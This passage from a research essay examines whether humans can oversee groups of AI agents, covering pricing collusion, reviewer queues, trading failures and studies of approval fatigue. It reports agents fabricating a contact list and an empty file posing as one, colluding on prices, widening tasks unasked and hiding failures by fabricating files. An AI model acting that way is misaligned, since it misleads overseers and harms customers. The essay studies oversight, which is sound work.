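Reviewers who miss a harm at the time may still hope to find its cause later and prevent a repeat. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can fail. Part of the record may be missing, because each agent's log covers only what that agent did. The record may be complete but make it hard to identify the step that mattered. Or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many reasonable actions together, which they call diffuse causation. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third. In the pricing example, an investigator could read every proposal and approval without finding one that caused the cartel.

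Records can also mislead other agents. Reid and colleagues recount an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, some of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Few reviewers would have refused permission to create an empty file. A label showing who made the file, and from what evidence, would have been more useful than an approval step.

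When agents belong to different firms, each firm keeps its own logs, and investigators may be unable to combine them. The firms may identify agents differently, and a word like "deadline" can mean different things in their systems. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared system of agent identities and a common log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each firm signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature would commit the firm to its account but would not prove the account true. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to make every firm join such a system.

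### Can the agents explain what happened?

Investigators could also ask the agents. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' judgements about a joint decision are a good guide to how they made it. The researchers had 400 pairs of agents play a game that people had played in an earlier study. Each agent chose one of nine places to look for food. Places with more food had a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result equally. Afterwards, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

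Both people and agents moved towards their partner's preferred level of risk, and both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. Among people, this bias was smaller in players whose choices gave more weight to their partner's results. The link was weaker among agents and no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of who was responsible therefore revealed little about how it had treated its partner. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such accounts for oversight.

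The warning is reasonable, but it rests on narrow evidence. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, and they used a scale to divide responsibility, without explaining their choices. Even among people, the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The notes and reasoning an agent writes while it works may be more useful. When Fish and colleagues replaced their pricing agents' notes, the agents set different prices, so the notes did affect behaviour. Reid and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning one of the best available tools for understanding its decisions, although it doesn't always match what the model then does.

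### Prices that nobody agreed on

Competition law has long dealt with harmful prices that no single firm set. Its main test is whether the firms had an agreement. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that Section 1 of the United States' Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act prohibit agreements that restrain trade. If Ana, Ben and Chloe never communicated and their agents only watched public prices, a court might find no agreement. Emails between agents about a minimum price, like those in the vending simulation, would be much stronger evidence of one. A court would still have to decide whether firms that knew nothing about the emails had agreed to anything.

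California's *AB 325*, one of two recent changes to the state's law, has covered common pricing algorithms since 1 January 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which includes any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. That might include a language model that sets prices for several shops after reading their competitors' listings. But the law bans using such a method only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if the user coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. The three shops have done neither. O'Brien, Caseria and Benedict, lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, think the ban may in practice cover much the same conduct as the older law.

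AB 325 may matter more for lowering the requirements for an initial complaint. Courts applying federal law have often dismissed cases about shared pricing software because those requirements are strict, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A complaint under California's law now only has to make an agreement plausible, and no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by each firm. If the case goes ahead, the customers' lawyers can demand the shops' costs, price histories and agents' notes, and assemble the data that none of the approvers had. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether the easier standard applies in federal courts.

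The second change, AB 1776 or the COMPETE Act, extends the Cartwright Act to anticompetitive conduct by a single firm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (LAist, *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law does not require an agreement, but its main target is monopoly, and each of the three shops has only a third of the customers. Legislators also removed the right of private parties to sue under it, according to Wilts's *Calif. monopoly bill heads to Newsom with narrower reach, fractured support* (2026). Customers who suspected the three shops would have to persuade a public authority to test whether the law applies.

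### Looking at the group instead

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these examples show only that reviewers see the wrong information. A reviewer who saw measures of the whole group's behaviour could spot many of the problems, and much of the necessary data already exists.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Who could collect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit margins of all sellers | Prices far above cost across a market | A competition authority that can demand cost records |
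| Prices that change together | Sellers that follow one another | The marketplace, or anyone who records public prices |
| How often agents undo each other's work | Conflicting instructions | The owner of the shared server or code |
| Total payments compared with a shared limit | Payments that are acceptable only separately | The firm that makes the payments |
| Time for an error to reach half the agents | A false belief that is spreading | Whoever can read all the agents' messages |

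Bisconti and colleagues call the last measure contagion velocity. They also propose tracking what share of agents adopt a risky behaviour and how far a group drifts from its original goal, but they have not tested any of the three measures.

Reviewers need several measures to interpret matching prices. Suppose three shops each change their price in 5% of hours. If they did so independently, all three would change price in the same hour with probability 0.05³, or about once a year. If it happens every week, something must connect them. The agents might be following one another, or the shops might share a supplier that changes its wholesale price every Monday. Cost data would help distinguish the two, because margins stay roughly level when shops only pass on higher costs.

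Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence that seeing the whole record helps. They gave an auditing agent the complete records of 100 runs, along with the firm's rules and permissions. It identified all 44 runs in which the researchers had confirmed the failure they were studying. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. Some of these were probably real, since the auditor could report any broken rule, but a human reviewer would have had to check them. Grok 4.20 Reasoning, given the same job, found only 18 of the 44.

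Another agent then changed the workflows to prevent the failures, for example by making each request carry the permissions of the person who first asked. In 100 new runs, the original failures returned only three times. But all the new runs used one model, and the auditor found 30 further problems in them. These results are encouraging for firms that own all their agents and have written down the rules the group must follow, but a marketplace has no similar rule for what the price of a product should be.

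### Who would look, and would they act?

The person who sees the problem also needs a reason to fix it. If Ana saw the margins of all three shops, she could refuse the price of 18 and insist on 11. If the others matched her, customers would save 630 a day, but her shop's profit would fall from 240 to 30, which her employer would probably not welcome. When a harm falls on outsiders, giving the approver better information does little good unless it also goes to someone responsible for protecting those outsiders.

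Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces watch for sellers whose prices rise together and require firms to share their monitoring of their own agents. A marketplace is well placed to do this because it sees every listing. But if it takes a percentage of each sale, it may earn more when prices are high. A competition authority has no such conflict and can demand cost records, though it usually acts after customers have paid. On the open internet, no single platform sits between the agents, so nobody has a full view by default.

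### How few tests cover groups

Developers could look for some of these problems before release by testing agents together, but they publish few such tests. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the documents where developers describe their tests of a new model. One was Vending-Bench Arena, and the other was a set of basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 that measured what groups of agents could do rather than how they tended to behave. Anthropic has published further group experiments elsewhere, but a shop that wants an agent to set its prices can still seldom look up how readily a given model colludes.

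Reports of real failures do not fill the gap. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record incidents that have already caused visible harm, while firms tend not to disclose failures they catch internally. They want a shared collection of these less dramatic failures, which could also show testers what to look for.

Even a developer that tests groups of models has to choose which groups to test. Lee's experiment showed that sellers' prices can depend on which other models share their market. If three shops can each choose from five models, there are 35 possible combinations, and a sixth model adds 21 more.

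## When agents act faster than people can review

Even a reviewer who would recognise a harmful action must review it before it takes effect to prevent the harm. With many agents at work, whether this is possible depends on how many actions need review, how long each review takes and how much delay the work can tolerate.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a company runs 45 agents, the number Anthropic used in its search for security flaws, and each takes one consequential action a minute, such as issuing a refund or changing a live website. Together they take 2,700 actions an hour. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each action can review 30 an hour, so reviewing everything would take 90 people working without a break, or two for every agent.

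If the company has only one reviewer and makes every action wait for approval, the agents can act only as fast as the reviewer works. The reviewer handles 30 actions an hour across all the agents, so each agent acts once every 90 minutes instead of once a minute.

A more practical arrangement is to have software send on only the actions that look risky. If it selects one in a hundred, 27 an hour reach the reviewer, who has time for 30. That sounds comfortable, but requests arrive irregularly, and the minutes a reviewer spends idle in a quiet spell are no help when five requests arrive together. The standard formula for a single queue gives an average delay, including the review itself, of

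1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (30 − 27) = 1/3 of an hour,

which is 20 minutes. Close to the reviewer's capacity, a slightly wider filter makes a large difference.

| Share of actions sent on | Requests an hour | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 13.5 | under 4 minutes |
| 1% | 27 | 20 minutes |
| 1.1% | 29.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1.2% | 32.4 | grows without limit |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times vary randomly around an average of two minutes (in an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer takes requests in order without breaks. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average delay would be 11 minutes. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average delay to about two and a half minutes. Agents that stop work while they wait also send fewer requests, which shortens the queue. Independence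 is the least safe assumption, because copies of one model tend to act alike. If all 45 agents run into the same fault and ask for approval at once, the last one waits 90 minutes.

The filter also has to identify dangerous actions before anyone reviews them. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the agents take 2.7 harmful actions an hour. A filter that selected 1% of actions at random would send the reviewer a harmful one about once every 37 hours. A useful filter must rank nearly all the harmful actions among the riskiest 1%, and if it misses a fifth of them, about 13 a day take effect without review. Sending the reviewer more actions to catch those would soon overload the reviewer. And a filter that scores actions one at a time has no basis for selecting the price proposals that Ana, Ben and Chloe approved, since each was harmless by itself.

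One consequential action a minute is a high rate for an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's public service, and Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. If an agent takes an action of any kind every five seconds, roughly the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, 45 agents take about 32,000 actions an hour. About 260 of these would be irreversible, enough work for nine reviewers. This estimate mixes data from different products, and reversible actions can do harm too, but it suggests that the number of reviewers a company needs can vary tenfold depending on which actions it chooses to have reviewed.

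### Where more reviewers do not help

Hiring more reviewers solves only the problem of volume. A person watching a running system also needs time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and stop it. If a fault costs £1,000 a minute and stopping it takes ten minutes, the company loses £10,000 no matter how many people are watching.

Some harm, such as a customer list emailed to the wrong address, is complete at once, so no reaction is fast enough.

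Financial markets have lived with fast automated decisions for longer than most industries, and regulators investigated two of their best-known failures in detail.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Two regulators investigated what programs had done in those minutes: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings, released on 18 May, and their main report, released on 30 September, almost five months after the drop.

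In the main report, the staff describe an investment fund that used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Each program followed its own rule, and together they produced a fall in prices that nobody had chosen. Researchers still argue about how much the fund's order contributed.

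The exchange's computers then paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Terrence Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, told the US Senate that the price was 1,056.75 when trading reopened and rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in the next three minutes. According to CME Group (2010), the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and buyers came back.

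A computer halted trading under a rule people had approved in advance, faster than anyone could have understood the situation. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single crash can't show what would have happened without it. But an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well that day. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee's members worried five seconds could be too short after major news, when traders need to work out what a price should be.

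The pause also covered only one market. Trading in individual shares continued elsewhere, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, which they could do because they had records of both sides and authority over them. A company whose agent has bought from a stranger on the open internet usually has no such records or authority.

### Knight Capital

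Knight Capital was a large US broker. On 1 August 2012 its automated order system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight's trading system took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the markets. Knight had stopped using one of the system's functions, Power Peg, years earlier but had left the code in place. Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 staff moved the code that tracked how much of the order had been filled, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth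 server switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because the count no longer stopped it.

Knight had several chances to notice. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Trading did not open until 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. At the opening, senior staff saw an account filling up with unexpected holdings. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

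Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute its staff took to stop the system. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have halted trading almost immediately.

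Nobody could have reviewed all 4 million trades one by one. At two minutes each, that would have taken one person about 64 years of full-time work. But the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the event. Knight could have had people review the decision to put the code into use, and that would probably have worked. The unread emails were a different kind of failure, because staff had time to read them and did not.

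### What trading programs have in common with language models

Neither case involved a language model. The trading programs followed fixed rules, and Knight's made about 1,500 trades a second. An LLM agent usually needs seconds for a single step, so one that has to produce text before each action can't trade that fast by itself. Knight's loss also came from one firm's faulty system, so it is evidence about reaction time but not about strategic interaction between agents.

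The difference in speed is less reassuring when agents can write programs. An agent may take a minute to write and start a script, but the script then runs as fast as any other software. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue did this, with scripts that requested a place 30 times a second. Like Knight's technician, a reviewer who approves a script makes one decision that sets off many rapid actions. The best time to review a script is before it starts, and the reviewer needs to know how often it will act and what will make it stop.

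### How long agents run alone

Most stretches of unattended work are still short. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's instruction and its next stop. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses separate data on the same agent, gives a median of about a minute and more than an hour for the top 0.1%. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a much longer experimental run, in which OpenAI's coding agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design tool.

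Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 540 actions in 45 minutes. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 18 hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The first half of 2026 also saw a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

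As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped, or how many they noticed too late.

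Agents also need less help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one intervention.

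People intervened in these tasks mainly because the agent needed help, but each intervention also gave them a chance to see what it was doing. As agents get stuck less often, people get fewer of these chances unless someone schedules them.

Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell agents, and most of it concerns software, where tests expose many mistakes quickly. It describes people supervising their own agents and includes little about agents dealing with other firms' agents.

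### Why a firm might drop review

A company that hires enough reviewers and accepts the delay could lose its customers to a faster rival. Anthropic expects institutions where agents have the advantage in speed or cost to end up with no people in them. Whether that happens depends partly on how the companies that deploy agents respond to each other's choices.

Suppose two delivery companies, A and B, use agents to send price quotes to customers. If both have a person review the quotes, each makes a profit of 10 a month. A company that drops review answers faster and takes business worth 4 from a rival that still reviews quotes. It also saves 1 in wages, but loses 3 on average to mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. If both drop review, neither is faster, so neither takes business from the other. The first number in each cell is company A's monthly profit and the second is company B's.

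| | B keeps review | B drops review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps review | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A drops review | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns 2 more by dropping review, whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 8 instead of 10.

Other numbers can give other results. Let g be the business a company takes from a slower rival, c the wages it saves and a the average cost to it of the extra mistakes. A company gains by dropping review if g + c is greater than a. Both companies are better off with review if a is greater than c. They are therefore in a dilemma only if

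c < a < c + g,

which in the example means a cost of mistakes between 1 and 5. Below 1, neither company wants review, and above 5, each keeps it without being told to. In between, a rule that makes both keep review leaves both better off. If mistakes also harm customers or bystanders, a government may have good reason to require review even when the companies would both prefer to do without it.

A rule requiring review deters a company only if the expected fine is more than the company gains by breaking the rule. That gain is g + c − a, or 2 a month. If inspectors would catch a breach in one month out of ten, the fine has to be above 20, which is two months' profit. The rule must also cover every company that competes for the same customers, since a company that obeys it while its rival is exempt earns only 6. Finally, the rule must say that approving actions unread doesn't count as review.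 Otherwise a company could hire someone to approve everything, keep its speed and pay only the wages.

As in other repeated games, the threat of retaliation could in theory keep both companies reviewing without a rule. Here, that requires a discount factor δ of at least (12 − 10) / (12 − 8), or 0.5. But each company would have to find out when the other had stopped reviewing, and outsiders rarely see how a company prepares its quotes. Reid and colleagues also point to gaps in coordination that markets and voluntary standards don't close.

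Since 2011, the SEC has required every US broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, so no broker can legally gain an advantage by leaving them out. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each order, which would make modern trading impossible.

The SEC's market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the loss. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements, without considering what would happen if its order system malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was under 3% of Knight's loss from the accident, so a larger one might not have made much difference to a firm that did not expect an accident. The game between the delivery companies assumes that both know what their mistakes will cost.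 A company that underestimates this cost may drop review even when keeping it would be in the company's own interest. In that case, inspecting the company before an accident would do more good than penalizing it afterward.

It is unclear how often companies face this dilemma. The rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users is weak evidence that they do, because users save time by manually approving fewer actions whether or not a competitor does the same.

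### Work that can wait

Defenders of human approval can answer that much of the work agents do is not urgent. A company that has spent three weeks choosing a supplier can wait another day for a manager to sign the order. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a guide for software engineers, treats waiting for people as an ordinary part of tasks that take days or weeks. The system stores the agent's progress, so the agent can stop overnight and then carry on. The guide also considers what happens when circumstances change during the wait. If a manager approves a purchase on Wednesday at a price the agent found on Monday, the agent should check the price again before it pays. An approval that states a maximum price and an expiry date handles most such cases.

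Reviewers can also save time by handling similar actions in batches. If a person can check 50 small refunds in ten minutes, one reviewer clears 300 an hour, and the 2,700 actions in the earlier example need nine people instead of 90. Reviewers can also spot problems in a batch that they could not see in any single item, such as three credits to the same customer that together exceed the firm's limit. But one bad refund is easier to overlook among 49 good ones, so the time saved depends on how well reviewers pay attention.

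Another option is to delay an action's effect without requiring approval. A company could hold every outgoing payment for an hour, during which a person could cancel it. This gives people time to prevent harm that would otherwise be immediate, and most payments need no review. But the hold has to be longer than the wait for review. In the queue with an average delay of 20 minutes, about one request in twenty takes more than an hour, so those payments would go out before anyone reviewed them unless the company blocked flagged payments until someone had decided.

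People can also approve a class of actions in advance. A manager might let an agent refund up to £50 to any existing customer, with a limit of £2,000 a day in total, and require approval for everything else. One decision covers thousands of refunds, and the daily limit reduces the damage if approving the class was a mistake. Users of coding agents already divide decisions in a similar way. Anthropic found that in a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

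Approving classes of actions helps less against harm that arises between firms, such as the loss of discounts when every shop matches its cheapest competitor. The approver would need to predict how competitors' agents will respond, which depends more on knowledge than on time.

Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer that regulators focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from lighter rules, but its objection is well founded where agents take many small actions, because approving each one would take too much time. Its alternative is weaker for actions that finish instantly, because people can't intervene in time unless something delays the action first.

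### Measuring what delay costs

The dispute over speed would be easier to settle if companies knew how much of their agents' work could wait. Existing data show how long agents run and roughly how many of their actions are irreversible, but not what losses a delay would cause. Companies could measure these losses by delaying randomly chosen actions by a minute, 20 minutes or a day and comparing the results with those of actions that went ahead immediately. For each kind of action, they would record lost sales, missed deadlines and changed prices, along with the mistakes people caught during the delay. Companies would then no longer have to guess the cost of asking in the earlier calculation of when approval is worthwhile.

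The results should report both the share of actions that can wait for review and the share of profit those actions bring in. If 95% of actions can wait 20 minutes without losing money, but the other 5% bring in most of the profit, companies will still be under pressure to drop review for that 5%.

A marketplace could also test why faster agents win more business. In some product categories it would delay the agents of a few randomly chosen sellers, and in others it would delay every seller's agents equally. If sellers lose business only when their competitors are not delayed, speed just moves customers from one seller to another, and a shared rule could make everyone wait with little loss of business overall. If sales fall even when all sellers wait, customers value the speed, and a rule that requires review would have to prevent enough harm to outweigh that loss.

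## How well people review when they have the time

A company that lets its agents wait for approval, or hires enough reviewers to keep up with them, still depends on the reviewers' judgment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The earlier calculation of when approval is worthwhile assumed that a reviewer catches four in five harmful actions, but in recent experiments with agents, reviewers caught a much smaller share.

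### Two older warnings

In "Ironies of automation", a short paper about industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves the operator with two jobs, watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill in running the process and diagnosing faults. Operators build that skill by running the process and seeing the results, and they lose this practice once a machine runs it. They also take over only when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before. Watching is also hard. A 2020 summary of the paper, also called *Ironies of automation*, quotes Bainbridge on studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened.

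Ben Green raised a similar doubt about the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let a government use an algorithm if a person has some control over the final decision. Green argues that if people cannot catch the algorithm's errors, this requirement makes things worse, because it provides false reassurance and reduces scrutiny while the errors continue. Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly rejects one claim in twenty, and an official signs every rejection but almost never overturns one. Without the official, legislators might have demanded better software. Green was writing about government algorithms before LLM agents existed, but a firm that cites human approval as a safeguard is open to the same criticism unless it knows how many errors its reviewers catch.

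### How attention and skill wear away

Suppose Maya approves the refunds that a shop's agent proposes. After two hundred sensible proposals, she reads the next one less carefully (approval fatigue). The agent reports that the customer's photo shows a broken lamp, and she accepts this without opening the photo (automation bias). She would have offered £40 on her own, but the agent proposes £90 and she settles on £80, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring). She did not follow the customer's earlier messages, so she does not know that another agent refunded half the price last week. After a year of handling no claims herself, she is worse at spotting false ones. Rest would cure her fatigue, but it would not restore her skill, and she still would not know about last week's refund.

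Much of the evidence for these effects comes from people who were not supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in aviation, on doctors who receive too many computer warnings, and on people who take advice from simpler AI systems. Some of this evidence applies imperfectly to people who approve an agent's actions. An operator can stop paying attention to a quiet display and nothing interrupts them, whereas an approval request holds up the work until somebody answers. The studies of attention therefore fit a human on the loop better than a human in the loop. The studies of doctors differ in another way, because a tired doctor who dismisses a warning still follows their own plan, while a tired user who clicks "approve" accepts the agent's plan.

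### What users of coding agents approve

The largest body of evidence on agents themselves comes from Anthropic, which sells them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Neither figure proves carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were harmful. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to disagree when the decision is about what they want done. But many have stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

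To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may be because people who approve without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner, and so make up more of the later group.

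Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a second language model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers mostly caught commands that auto mode also blocked. They blocked only 6 of the 116 it allowed, and would have blocked about 16 if their catches had been independent of auto mode's. Having a tester review everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

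The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also benefits when agents run longer without stopping. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The earlier calculation supports that advice. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistaken database deletions saves the firm £68 per request on average, and one who catches 5% saves £25, both well above the £5 that asking costs. Even poor review can be worth paying for when the possible loss is large enough, but the firm would be wrong to treat a deletion as safe because somebody approved it.

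Fatigue also means that asking for approval more often can make it less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a budget and argues that the safest policy sends only some of an agent's actions for review. Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate the trade-off roughly. A reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests when shown only a few requests, but 5% by the end of a long stream. If a filter selects a handful of requests that include 60% of the harmful actions, the reviewer stops about 10% of all harmful actions (0.60 × 17%), compared with 5% late in the unfiltered stream. The filter does better as long as it sends more than about 29% (5/17) of the harmful actions for review.

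### Errors that nothing announces

Dangerous commands are visible to anyone who reads them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that take some work to find. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check caught in two, and contained an error that the check missed in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, and they decided when each task was finished.

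The reviewers found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the tasks they got wrong, most still ran the program and asked the agent questions, but they often chose tests that could not have revealed the error.

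A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners resolved 17%, although both groups were small. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because knowing how to program helped people supervise an agent, while practice at delegating work apparently did not.

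### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

Interviews suggest why active people still miss errors. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers put effort into setting limits and drafting plans with the agent, but rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they used four shortcuts:

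- they assumed that the agent had followed its plan;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed summaries and explanations for anything odd;
- they trusted the agent in areas they did not know themselves.

One developer used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. Although he had read every line, he admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

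Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible, since a good test can reveal more than an hour of reading. Assuming that the agent followed its plan is riskier, because developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that agents changed the criteria or widened the task on their own. They also found that the code could be poor even when an agent kept to the plan.

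There is less evidence that people lose skill by supervising agents. Several of the 17 developers said they understood code less well when they had not written it. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. These are only reports and worries, and measuring the loss would require testing the same developers without an agent before and after a year of using one, and comparing them with developers who had kept writing code themselves.

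### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which developers train models on tired reviewers' approvals. Through this loop, a reviewer's temporary tiredness would have a lasting effect on the model. Suppose one plan in ten contains a mistake, and an agent can present a plan either in detail or in one confident sentence. An alert reviewer catches eight in ten of the mistakes in detailed plans, so she approves 92% of those plans. She approves only half of the one-sentence plans, because the rest leave out too much. A tired reviewer catches one in ten of the mistakes in detailed plans, so she approves 99% of them, and she approves every one-sentence plan. If the developer rewards the model for each approval, training on the alert reviewer's decisions strongly favours detailed plans, while training on the tired reviewer's decisions slightly favours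 one-sentence plans.

A model could also learn which failures users tend to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files.

The strength of the loop would depend on which decisions developers train on. They can learn very little from users' decisions on single commands, 97% of which are approvals. They can learn far more from users' rejections of 39% of plans, at least about what users want. Developers could test for the loop by planting equally serious mistakes in plans written by successive versions of a model and giving the plans to fresh reviewers. If reviewers catch fewer mistakes with each version, the plans are becoming harder to check.

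### Testing the repairs

Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes. Reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and would review related actions in batches. Employers would plant known errors, rotate people between tasks, and bar anyone who profits from an action from approving it. Most of these ideas come from other kinds of work, and few have been tested in experiments with agents.

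Recording one's own judgement first has the clearest experimental support, though the experiment used a simple advice program. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to improve meals by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting an answer.

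| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
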